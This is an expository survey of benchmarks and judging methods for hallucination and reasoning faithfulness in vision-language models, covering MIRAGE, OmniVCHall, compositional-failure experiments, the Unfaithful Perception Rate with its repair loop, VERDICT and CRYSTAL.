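MontageLie applies more directly when a VLM reasons about a series of images, because events in a video do have a true sequence. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 12 VLMs frames from real videos, either in chronological order or shuffled, and asked about 544 claims that the videos contradict. Each model answered every question five times.

Shuffling the frames hardly changed how often the models accepted the false claims. For six proprietary models, the average rate rose from 7.61% to 7.92%. For six models with publicly available weights, it fell from 9.01% to 8.46%. No model's rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points.

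These are averages, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions could cancel out. The rates were also low to begin with, perhaps because the content of the frames could often refute a claim regardless of their order. The stable rates therefore do not show that the models understood the sequence and recovered it after the shuffling. A model that ignored frame order would produce the same result.

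## Correct parts, wrong combination: compositional hallucination benchmarks

MontageLie's false summaries are made of true events. Similarly, a VLM can get every part of a question right separately and still get the whole question wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a chart question asking for the sum of two values. A model may read both values correctly, and add them correctly when given the numbers, yet give a wrong sum when given only the chart and the question.

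Yes-or-no questions about single objects, as in POPE, would miss errors of combination because the model would answer each question correctly. Several recent benchmarks therefore try to confirm that a model understood the parts before attributing its error to how it combined them. If this check is weak, some of the errors they count may come from misunderstanding the parts.

### Two senses of "compositional"

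Researchers call these errors "compositional", but they use the word in two senses.

One sense of "compositional" is about combining visual properties. To answer "Is the fallen cup blue?", a model has to attach a posture and a colour to the same cup. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the word this way and treats questions about counts and positions as hard because they involve more such attachments. A model that makes this type of mistake has misread the image. A set-based check can catch the mistake, but only if the claims stay whole. In the cups photograph, "the fallen cup is blue" is false, but splitting it into "a cup has fallen" and "a cup is blue" produces two true claims.

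In its other sense, "compositional" refers to combining reasoning steps. *Explain Before You Answer* (2025), a survey of "compositional visual reasoning", covers systems that break a question into smaller steps, and warns that they can still produce plausible steps that the image does not support. One such question is how many cups stand upright after the blue ones are removed. The model may see everything correctly and still go wrong, as in variant B of the cups chain.

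OmniVCHall mainly tests for compositional hallucination in the first sense and MIRAGE in the second, although MIRAGE uses the term "reasoning hallucinations". Simple compositional hallucination is closer to the second sense, since it concerns combining visual work with language work.

### Simple compositional hallucination

In *Discovering Compositional Hallucinations in LVLMs*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe that most research treats errors in handling text and errors in reading images separately. They define simple compositional hallucination (SCHall) as a hallucination that arises when a model combines the two tasks, even though it makes neither type of error. A model would fit this definition if it could recognise the Japanese flag and knew that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, but named the wrong city when shown the flag and asked for that country's capital.

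Their preliminary analysis has two findings:

- "Visual abstraction" fails under compositional questions. In the flag example, the model would fail to get "Japan" from the picture once the question is about a capital.
- The presence of an image makes the model's language processing worse. The model would get "Japan" from the picture but lose track of the capital.

The first finding complicates the definition. If the model misreads the flag only when the question is compound, the error is still visual, but the separate test of flag recognition did not detect it.

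The second effect may be small for easy tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave two models the correct chart values as text, adding the chart image lowered accuracy only from 86.8% to 85.4% for one model and from 94.3% to 92.1% for the other.

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark, SCBench, and developed a remedy, VLR-distillation. Distillation generally means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of the same model under easier conditions. They report that VLR-distillation reduces SCHall and improves results on public benchmarks, including some that test general ability.

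### MIRAGE: filtering out perception errors

Dong and colleagues tried to remove perception errors from MIRAGE before comparing models. They collected about 18,000 questions from public datasets and the internet, on topics such as geometry, arithmetic, statistics and spatial reasoning. They kept the 1,329 questions that three open VLMs often got wrong despite describing the images accurately. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, checked the descriptions. The remaining errors should therefore be reasoning errors.

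Each question comes with a reference chain, a sequence of correct reasoning steps. OpenAI's o3-mini drafted the chains, and DeepSeek-R1 refined them using the known answers. A human expert and Grok 3 then checked every chain, and the expert settled any disagreement.

MIRAGE has three kinds of score:

- **Accuracy** is the share of questions with the right final answer. If a chart does not give exact values, an answer counts as right when its relative error is small enough.
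- **Factuality** measures overlap with the reference chain. DeepSeek-V3 extracts up to ten steps from the model's chain and matches them with the reference steps. The score is the step F1 introduced in the first section. A second F1 does the same for claims, which include detailed calculations.
- **LLMs Hallucination Score (LHS)** comes from three judge models that grade the whole chain on factual accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, use of concepts and choice of strategy. Each judge compares the chain with three wordings of the reference, so the score averages 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 grades. Despite its name, a higher LHS means fewer hallucinations.

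The factuality score still ignores order, because the matching only checks whether a step appears somewhere in the other list. The LHS judges read the whole chain and could notice a misplaced conclusion, though order is not one of their five criteria.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Step F1 | Claim F1 | LHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 47.6 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 0.75 |
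| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.8 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.8 | 23.1 | 18.8 | 0.34 |

Across all the models tested, every pair of scores has a correlation between 0.86 and 0.98, partly because the models differ so much in general ability. The scores can rank models of similar strength differently. For example, o1 has the best accuracy but a slightly lower LHS than GPT-4o.

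Training on final answers can also improve a model's reasoning steps. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, and gave it hints from another model during the test. Its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 37.1% and its step F1 from 34.7 to 43.3. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training, since the hints alone raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

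### Did the models really see the image?

MIRAGE's filter is limited because it shows only that three particular models could describe an image, and o1 or a 3-billion-parameter model might not be able to. A general description can also be accurate but omit the detail the question depends on, such as which of two angles is larger.

The types of error that remain give some reason for doubt. Among other types of error, Dong and colleagues counted spatial hallucinations, which come from misinterpreting spatial relationships. Logical errors are much rarer in the largest Qwen2.5-VL model than in the smallest, but the rate of spatial errors only falls from 36.7% to 29.2%. Some of these spatial errors are surely errors of reasoning. A model can describe the six squares of an unfolded cube correctly and still be wrong about which faces touch after folding. But if a model writes that one object is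 left of another when it is on the right, it has misread the image, even if it described the image accurately on another occasion.

The rates are also somewhat unstable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a logical hallucination rate of 64.7% in one comparison and 68.9% in another, so differences of a few points between models may mean little.

### OmniVCHall: several properties at once in video

In *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Zha and colleagues (2026) compare questions about one aspect of a video with questions about several. Their benchmark, OmniVCHall, has 9,027 questions about 823 videos (423 real and 400 AI-generated). Most of the videos last 2 to 10 seconds. People wrote a detailed caption for each video, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions, and annotators corrected them.

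The questions cover eight types of hallucination: object, scene, event, action, relation, attribute, temporal and camera. Camera hallucination is the new type, and models made the most errors on it. For example, if the camera zooms in on a parked car, a model may report that the car is driving towards the viewer. A question that combines attribute, action and camera might ask whether the red car moves forward while the camera stays still.

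On a conference poster, Xing and colleagues define a compositional case more strictly, as one in which removing any one type of evidence makes the answer unsupported or wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues use a similar rule for the premises of reasoning steps. But Xing and colleagues' annotators labelled the types of evidence each question involves, which is easier than showing that the answer needs all of them.

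Some multiple-choice questions include the option "All are correct" or "None of the above", so a model has to check every option instead of picking the most plausible one and ignoring the rest. About 24–34% of the multiple-choice questions have such an option, depending on the type of video and question, and models were clearly less accurate on these. They might have checked the options carelessly, but they might also have learned from ordinary tests that "None of the above" is rarely the answer.

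Xing and colleagues tested 39 models. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 0.77, followed by GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen3-VL model at 0.76. People scored 0.95. The models' accuracy was lower on combined questions than on single ones, by 5.71% in one comparison and 9.32% in the other, presumably for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions respectively.

### How large a drop should we expect?

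OmniVCHall's single questions are not the parts of its combined questions. A model may therefore answer the single questions about a video correctly but fail a combined question because of something the single questions did not cover.

There is also a simpler explanation for the drop. A question with more parts gives the model more chances to make an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model judges any single part correctly with probability p, a combined yes-or-no question has two parts, and mistakes on the parts are independent. If both parts are true, the model answers correctly when it accepts both, which has probability p². If one part is false, it answers correctly when it spots the false part (p), or when it misses the false part but wrongly rejects the true one ((1 − p)²). If half the questions have the answer "yes", then:

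expected accuracy = (p² + p + (1 − p)²) / 2

The table applies this formula to the two models for which Xing and colleagues give detailed results. It also includes their remedy, TriCD.

| Model | Single yes/no questions (p) | Expected on combined | Actual on combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with TriCD | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
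| VideoLLaMA3-7B with TriCD | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The match for the unmodified models is probably partly luck, because some questions may have more than two parts and the answers may not be evenly balanced. Still, ordinary mistakes on the parts are enough to produce a drop this large, so the drop alone is not evidence that the models have special difficulty combining the parts.

TriCD leaves the VLM's weights unchanged. It runs the model on the original video, a distorted copy and a version that emphasises important regions. It then favours answers that the emphasised version makes more likely and penalises those that the distorted copy makes more likely. TriCD raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 0.67 to 0.73. With TriCD, the model did better on combined yes-or-no questions than the formula predicts, which suggests that the method helps with these questions in particular. TriCD's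 components are trained on rewards for correct answers, so they might also have learned something about how the questions are phrased.

A fairer comparison keeps the parts the same. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs captions that combine objects, attributes and relations with versions that list them separately, and makes matching changes to both. Combining the parts consistently lowered accuracy, but it did not explain all of the loss.

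Comparisons between question types need similar care. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* found that error rates were 27.5 to 39.2 percentage points higher on position and counting questions than on attribute and part questions, and that the gap was widest for the most accurate model. But each of these two groups of questions used images from a different collection, so the images may explain some of the gap.

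### Testing the parts and the whole on the same question

A correct answer to an isolated question does not prove that the model interprets the image the same way when it answers a longer one. *DRScaffold* (2026) points out that a model may correctly deny that an object is present and still invent properties for it when a more complex question mentions it. For example, the model says there is no jug when asked directly, but describes the jug's handle when asked whether it points towards the blue cups.

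Wang and colleagues have the best control of the studies discussed here, because they test the same model on the same question in three ways:

- **Extract:** the model receives the image and the full question, and writes down the values it needs.
- **Solve:** it receives the question and the correct values without the image, and gives the answer.
- **Direct:** it receives the image and the question, and gives only the answer.

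The questions use charts and computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. Each question asks for the larger of two numbers, their difference or their sum. The values come from the data behind the images, so a program can mark all three tests exactly.

A composition failure is a question on which Extract and Solve succeed but Direct fails. Wang and colleagues report two rates:

- Composition failure share = composition failures / all Direct errors
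- Composition failure rate = composition failures / questions on which Extract and Solve both succeed

| Images | Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Failure share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| Charts | Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| Charts | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 28.7 |
| Charts | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 28.8 |
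| Shapes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 94.5 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| Shapes | Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9 | 99.0 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 57.7 |

InternVL3.5 passed both Extract and Solve on 948 of the 1,077 chart questions, but answered 272 of those 948 wrongly in the Direct test. Molmo2 could rarely extract the counts from the scenes of shapes, so most of its errors there were failures of extraction. But it also failed the Direct test on more than half of the shape questions where it had passed both Extract and Solve.

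Strict marking does not explain the failures. When Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions twice and ignored formatting mistakes for two of the models, the failure rate stayed between 27.6% and 34.5%.

Even this control can't locate the error, because Extract and Direct are separate runs of the model. The Direct answer contains no values, so we can't tell whether the model misread the chart in that run or read it correctly and added wrongly. The experiment shows that the model has both abilities, but not that both worked when it gave the wrong answer.

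### Writing the values down

In the Direct test, the model also cannot write any steps, and this seems to cause much of the problem. Wang and colleagues had each model write down the values in one run, then answer from its own values in a second run without the image. Accuracy on charts rose to between 75.1% and 90.7%. Telling the models to identify the relevant values but report only the answer did not reliably help, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.1% with that instruction.

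Wang and colleagues then trained the models to write the values and the answer in one response, and varied which came first. The figures are for chart questions.

| What the model learns to write | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Molmo2-O-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85.1 | 77.3 |
| Answer, then values | 85.1 | 79.4 |
| Values, then answer | 91.7 | 91.5 |

Answer-first responses follow the order of variant C, which states the conclusion before its grounds. Both orders contain the same information, but the values help much more when they come before the answer, because the model can then use them to produce it. Replacing the values with a meaningless placeholder gave no consistent benefit either, so the length of the response does not explain the improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that order affects how a VLM arrives at an answer, at least in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions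 with a simple structure.

The written values also make most of the remaining errors easy to classify. In one run, the trained Qwen2.5-VL wrote wrong values for 120 of the 1,077 chart questions. It still answered 36 of those correctly, perhaps often because a small misreading does not change which of two bars is taller. When the values were right, only 10 of 957 answers were wrong. But in arithmetic with three values, 48 of 245 answers were wrong even though the model had written the correct values. A program could sort these cases because it had the correct values for every question. Most reasoning chains have no such list, so a checker has to compare each perception step with the image.

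## Judging each step against the image: the visual faithfulness framework

Uppaal and colleagues use a VLM judge to make this comparison. They object to set-based detectors because a chain is "a compositional trajectory", in which perception and inference steps alternate. They propose methods for measuring visual faithfulness, which is whether a chain's perception steps agree with the image, and for repairing the steps that do not.

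The measure needs no reference chain, no list of the objects in the image and no training. It ignores the final answer and does not test whether the model uses its written steps to reach that answer. Experiments such as HIVE and VFaith address that question.

### How the judge labels a chain

The procedure has five stages:

1. **Generation:** The VLM under test receives an image and a question, and writes a reasoning chain and an answer.
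2. **Description:** The judge briefly describes the image, so that its later verdicts depend on what is there and less on what such images usually contain.
3. **Segmentation:** The judge splits the chain into steps. In practice, each sentence is a step.
4. **Type:** The judge labels each step as either perception or "reasoning", which is the paper's word for inference.
5. **Faithfulness:** The judge labels each perception step as faithful or unfaithful. An unfaithful step misrepresents or contradicts the image. Inference steps get no label.

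In one of Uppaal and colleagues' examples, the question is which of two drawn solutions contains more solute. The model counts five particles in solution A and four in solution B, then concludes that the answer is A. The sample answer sheet marks one of the two perception steps as unfaithful, so one of the counts is wrong. The conclusion is not evaluated, although it depends on both counts.

The description in stage 2 is not independent of the chain, because the judge receives both in one prompt. A judge that has just read "there are six cups" may be more likely to count six. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples of small judge models making this kind of error. They rely too much on the response and give high scores to fluent answers that miscount objects or get colours wrong.

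### The Unfaithful Perception Rate

The judge's labels produce a single number, the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR):

UPR = number of unfaithful sentences / number of perception sentences

Only perception sentences can be unfaithful, so the rate lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The chain about the two solutions scores 1/2. Uppaal and colleagues calculate the rate over a whole dataset, presumably by adding up the sentences from all chains before dividing. Chains with more perception sentences then count for more. If one chain has one false perception sentence out of two and another has none out of eight, the pooled rate is 10%, whereas the average of the two chains' rates is 25%.

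The denominator depends on where the judge draws the line between perception and inference. Step 5 of the cups chain, "Two stand upright", follows from steps 3 and 4 but also describes something visible in the photograph, so a judge could reasonably call it either. *Lost in Perception* (2026), which covers physics and geometry diagrams, counts recognising the principle that a diagram depicts as perception. It also traces single failures in which a wrongly identified element leads to a wrong explanation and then to a wrong value, and it classes all three errors as perception. Uppaal and colleagues' judge would probably label some of them as reasoning and leave them out of the rate.

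On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about visual details, the more accurate of four 7-billion-parameter models tended to have higher UPRs. OpenVLThinker had the highest accuracy (50.7%) and the highest UPR (11.8%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest of both (30.7% and 6.9%). Four models are too few to establish a pattern. A model could lower its UPR by making vaguer statements, since "there are several cups" is faithful but doesn't help count them.

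### How closely the judges match people

To check the judges, Uppaal and colleagues sampled 300 questions from the MMEvalPro benchmark, 100 from each of its three source datasets (MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista). ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated the chains. Two of the paper's authors then counted the perception steps and unfaithful steps in each chain. The chains averaged 5.7 steps. One annotator counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per chain and the other 3.4, and both counted an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps.

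The measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, in a version called ICC(3,1). For two raters it is:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B measures how much the average count varies between chains. W measures how much the raters disagree about individual chains after allowing for any overall difference in their counts. Suppose one rater finds 0, 0, 1 and 3 unfaithful steps in four chains, and the other finds 0, 1, 1 and 2. B is 7/3 and W is 1/3, so the ICC is 0.75. If the second rater had counted one more unfaithful step in every chain, the ICC would still be 0.75.

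| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Uppaal and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as acceptable. The three stronger judges count perception steps almost as people do, but are clearly worse at counting false ones. Agreement on false steps also varies with the type of question. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it was 0.73 on MathVista but 0.56 on ScienceQA. For MMMU, it is 0.82 in one table and 0.70 in another for what appears to be the same prompt, so at least one figure is probably a mistake.

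Uppaal and colleagues also varied the prompt for Claude 4 Sonnet. Leaving out the description of the image lowered agreement on false steps from 0.69 to 0.66. Asking the judge to both describe the image and justify each label gave 0.65, perhaps because the task became too complicated. These differences are small for 300 chains, and most of the benefit of the description came from ScienceQA. They also tried giving the judge the coordinates of objects in the image, but dropped the comparison because the software that located the objects made too many mistakes.

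### What an agreement of 0.69 permits

The ICC compares the number of steps marked false in each chain, which is a more lenient test than comparing the labels on each step. If an annotator marks only step 1 as false and the judge marks only step 2, both counts are 1 and the ICC treats them as agreeing perfectly. The ICC of 0.69 therefore does not measure how often the judge picks out the right step. Uppaal and colleagues also do not separately report how well the two annotators agreed with each other. If that agreement was also about 0.7, the judge is as good as a person at this task, but if it was 0.9, the judge is a good deal worse.

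Such a judge is more useful for comparing models than for checking one chain, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over hundreds of chains. Systematic disagreements do not. Suppose a judge catches 70% of false perception steps and never flags a true one. The measured UPR will be 14% for a model whose true rate is 20%, and 7% for a model whose true rate is 10%. Both figures are too low, but the ranking and ratio are correct. This only works if the judge misses the same share of errors in both models.

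In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a medical student and a judge model both rated 355 individual reasoning steps about medical images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was above 0.66 on both of the paper's criteria. This suggests a judge can be moderately reliable on single steps too, although the comparison relies on one student.

Judges do better on simpler tasks. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether a description of a visual puzzle correctly identified its shapes, panels and answer options. GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86. But it gave a single yes-or-no verdict on each whole description, and some of the tested models were so weak that many of their failures were obvious.

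Newer judges also miss errors. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) inserted errors into more than 4,000 outputs and gave them to four VLMs commonly used as evaluators. In some cases the evaluators missed more than half of the errors, and they had particular trouble with spatial errors and with fine details of how properties combine. Those errors matter for reasoning chains because later steps use details such as "the fallen cup is not blue."

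A judge model that perceives images poorly can be given their contents as text. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) supplies a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a photograph with their attributes and positions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the graph instead of the photograph and scores the faithfulness of the whole chain. On 198 items, it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A second judge, GPT-5.6, ranked nine models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.88). However, somebody has to prepare a scene graph for each image, and the judge may mistake a true statement for a hallucination if the graph omits the object it describes.

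Sousa and colleagues found the same gap between answers and reasoning in newer models. Four of the nine models they tested answered at least 79% of questions correctly but had "shortcut rates" above 39%. A shortcut is a correct answer with reasoning that the judge marked as unfaithful.

### Repairing the first unfaithful step

Uppaal and colleagues also use a judge to correct chains, in a loop that they call self-reflection:

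1. The VLM writes a chain.
2. A detector looks for the first unfaithful perception step. If it finds none, the chain is finished.
3. The VLM rewrites that one sentence, with an instruction that says it describes the image incorrectly. The detector checks the new sentence, and the VLM gets up to three attempts.
4. The VLM continues the chain from the rewritten sentence, and the detector checks the new steps in the same way.

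"Self-reflection" is a loose name for the method, because the detector is usually Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model that flags which sentence the small model should reconsider. The detector's instructions differ slightly from the judge's because they exclude visual errors that are irrelevant to the question.

The framework uses an outside detector because the small model is poor at finding its own mistakes. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, its F1 on unfaithful steps was 30.8, and three detectors that used the model's internal states scored even lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.8. But Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the reference labels, so the score shows that the two Claude models agree closely. Neither agreed nearly as closely with people, although the F1 and the ICC are not directly comparable. The most likely explanation is that the two models often make the same mistakes.

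### Does the repair work?

The table gives the results before and after repair, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector and Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | ThinkLite-VL | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | ThinkLite-VL | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
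| MMVP | ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| MMVP | OpenVLThinker | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| MMVP | Ocean-R1 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MMVP | MM-Eureka | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

The UPR fell by more than half in every row. Accuracy rose in five of the six rows, but MMVP has only 300 questions, so Ocean-R1's gain there is one correct answer and OpenVLThinker's loss is nine. The gain on HallusionBench, which has 1,000 questions, is more convincing.

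The fall in the UPR probably overstates the improvement. The loop rewrites a sentence until one Claude model accepts it, and another Claude model then measures the remaining errors. Suppose the detector misses the same false steps as the judge in the earlier example, which catches 70% of them. If 20% of perception steps are false and the loop corrects every error the detector catches, the measured UPR falls from 14% to 0%, while the true rate falls from 20% to 6%. Uppaal and colleagues compared the judge with people only on chains that had not been through the loop, so they did not rule this out.

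Another of their experiments suggests that shared blind spots are not the whole explanation. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector and Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, the UPR on MMVP still fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.0% to 32.0%. With ThinkLite-VL as its own detector, the UPR was 6.5% and accuracy 33.3%. More faithful chains therefore do not automatically bring better answers, and neither does rewriting sentences by itself. The gain in accuracy with Claude may come partly from a hint. When a question has only a few possible answers, learning that "the dog faces left" is wrong nearly reveals the right one.

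The loop also fails often. Of the 5,532 steps it tried to rewrite, it corrected 2,096 on the first attempt, 794 on the second and 425 on the third. It failed to correct the other 2,217, or 40%, and the published algorithm leaves the last failed version of each in the chain. Uppaal and colleagues' claim that most unfaithful steps are corrected within one regeneration is true only of the steps that the loop eventually corrected.

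They suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe these cases correctly. The rewriting prompt may also contribute, because it includes the model's own faulty sentence. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) warns that an existing response can affect how a model interprets the input, so revision can reinforce false claims instead of removing them. Its proposed system, TIGER, avoids this by extracting facts from the input and the output separately before selecting claims to repair.

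### Where order enters

Uppaal and colleagues criticize other detectors for ignoring the structure of a chain, but their own UPR also ignores most of it. The rate divides one count by another, and they describe the judge on their project page as evaluating each step independently. Reordering the steps therefore cannot change the UPR if the labels stay the same. Like FaithScore, the UPR leaves out inference, so correct arithmetic on a wrong count does not worsen the score further.

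The table shows the four variants of the cups chain and the lucky chain, assuming an ideal judge. Step 5 could count as either type, so the table gives the UPR for both labels.

| Chain | UPR if step 5 is inference | UPR if step 5 is perception | First step to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: miscount at the start | 1/3 | 2/4 | Step 1 |
| B: wrong inference | 0/3 | 1/4 | None, or step 5 |
| C: conclusion too early | 0/3 | 0/4 | None |
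| D: harmless reordering | 0/3 | 0/4 | None |
| Lucky chain | 2/3 | 2/4 | Step 1 |

If the judge uses the first label, variant B passes, as it does in any check of perception steps alone. If the judge uses the second, it catches the error, but only by treating a failed inference as a misreading. The repair loop would then prompt the model to re-examine the photograph, although the model had already detected the fallen cup and needed instead to take it into account. Variants C and D get the same score with either label.

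Order does matter in the repair loop, because the loop looks for the first unfaithful step and rewrites everything after it. This works well for variant A, where the model corrects "six cups" to "five cups" and can then redo both subtractions with the right number. The loop doesn't need to classify steps 4 and 5 as errors in their own right.

But the loop chooses which steps to redo by their position in the chain rather than by whether they depend on the error, which causes two problems. In variant A, it also discards steps 2 and 3, which were true and did not depend on the miscount, and the model could get them wrong the second time. The loop also keeps every step before the error, even a conclusion that relies on the false claim. Suppose a chain in the order of variant C overlooks the fallen cup. It first concludes that three cups stand upright, then claims that none of the others lies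 on its side. If the detector treats the conclusion as inference, the loop corrects the later claim but keeps the conclusion, so the repaired chain contradicts itself. A dependency graph would avoid both problems by showing that only steps 4 and 5 need redoing in variant A, and that the early conclusion needs redoing in the second example.

### The steps without a verdict

A perfect UPR rules out only misperceptions of the image. A chain can also misapply outside knowledge, misunderstand the question, or reason incorrectly, which are the other three error types in *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of chains with exactly one error each.

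The reasoning steps that this framework leaves unjudged also seem to matter for the final answer. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 reasoning models on 1,340 questions about images and videos, and used a text-only judge to compare each reasoning chain with prepared steps. Perception errors were the most common type of hallucination, but reasoning errors were more strongly associated with wrong answers.

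That finding needs some care, because many chains contained both types of error. If a model miscounts the cups and then subtracts correctly from the wrong total, a judge that compares the result with a prepared step may well record a reasoning error too. Some of the harm that Huang and colleagues attribute to reasoning could therefore have started with misreading the image. Still, chains with only reasoning errors were also more common among wrong answers than among right ones, and the UPR would miss those.

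A model can also describe the image correctly and then use that description poorly. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) measured this on mathematics problems that require information from a figure. Vision-SR1-7B correctly stated 74.6% of the visual facts on a prepared list, but then left about half of those facts unused or used them with inconsistent values. It answered 41.8% of the problems correctly. This is similar to variant B.

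Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, extend judging to inference steps without training a step scorer. While a VLM writes its chain, the system samples several candidates for the next step, and three judge models give each candidate a score from 0 to 1:

- The Visual judge checks whether the image supports the step.
- The Logical judge checks whether the step follows from the steps before it.
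- The Contextual judge checks whether the step keeps to the question.

VERDICT then adjusts the scores to take account of disagreement. Each judge's adjusted score is a compromise between its original score and the average of the other two:

adjusted score = (average of the others' adjusted scores + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

A larger λ makes a judge change its score less. λ is 1.5 for the Visual judge, 1.0 for the Logical judge and 0.8 for the Contextual judge. The system accepts a step if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average. If no candidate passes, the system takes the candidate with the best balance of confidence and agreement, so a doubtful step can still enter the chain.

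An example in the paper suits variant C, in which "two stand upright" comes before the steps that support it. The statement is true of the photograph and relevant to the question but does not follow from what the model has written so far, so the judges might give it 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their average of 0.71 is high enough, but VERDICT rejects the step because they differ from that average by too much, 0.11 on average. Three original scores of 0.7 would pass, although they have the same average as 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9.

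The Logical judge should also flag step 5 of variant B, since its input includes the mention of the fallen cup in step 3. It should accept the order of variant D, as long as it does not require every observation to follow from the one before. In principle, then, VERDICT can tell apart all the variants that the UPR cannot distinguish.

Sinha and colleagues report that the framework improved results on six benchmarks by up to 5.95% and never made them worse than the unaided model's. These results show that the judges' scores help to choose between candidate steps, but they do not show how often the judges are right about a given step. The judges also treat previously accepted steps as correct, so if the Visual judge wrongly accepts "there are six cups", the Logical judge will probably approve "removing the blue cups leaves four".

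## Comparing a chain with a reference chain: CRYSTAL

A checker with a correct chain to compare against does not need to look at the image. MIRAGE scores chains this way, but its matching ignores the order of the steps. In March 2026, Barrios and Jin's *Beyond Final Answers* introduced CRYSTAL (Clear Reasoning via Yielded Steps, Traceability and Logic), a benchmark that adds a score for order.

In CRYSTAL's opening example, LLaVA-v1.6-7B has to identify the smallest of three Xbox consoles in an image. It correctly picks the middle one, but its chain says that the middle console is larger than the others. Grading only the final answer would earn the model full marks, whereas CRYSTAL scores its steps 0.15 out of 1.

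CRYSTAL contains 6,372 questions from five existing datasets. Nearly half are competition mathematics and about a third are school science. The rest concern everyday scenes, fine visual details and charts. The reference chains have 3 to 42 steps, averaging 11.6.

### Building the reference chains

Barrios and Jin produced the chains in four stages:

1. **Writing:** Four open VLMs from different families (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-76B, Gemma3-27B and Llama 4 Maverick) each receive the image, the question and the correct answer. They list steps that justify the answer.
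2. **Clustering:** A program groups steps with similar meanings, keeps the most typical wording from each group and puts the remaining steps in order. In one example, this reduces 48 candidate steps to 8.
3. **Automatic check:** A fifth model, Molmo-72B, checks that the steps are consistent, contain no unexplained jumps, agree with the image and lead to the correct answer.
4. **Human check:** An annotator checks the same four points and can edit the steps.

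A chain that fails a check goes back to the first stage, which happened to fewer than 5% of the questions.

The order of the steps initially follows "the original question logic", and any later round stays as close as possible to the previous order. The program also enforces some dependencies, such as requiring a step that identifies an object to come before a step that counts it. So the program uses some of the arrows of a dependency graph, but CRYSTAL scores models against a single finished sequence.

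The checks do not catch everything. In one printed example, the task is to choose which question a snowboard experiment can answer. The correct answer is listed as B, but the reference steps rule out B and support A. The letter may be a labelling mistake, but the example should not have passed while its steps and answer disagreed.

### Match F1 and Ordered Match F1

To compare a model's chain with the reference, a program turns every step into a vector that represents its meaning. It then measures the similarity of each pair of steps by the cosine of the angle between their vectors (the cosine similarity). Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated sentences usually score close to 0.

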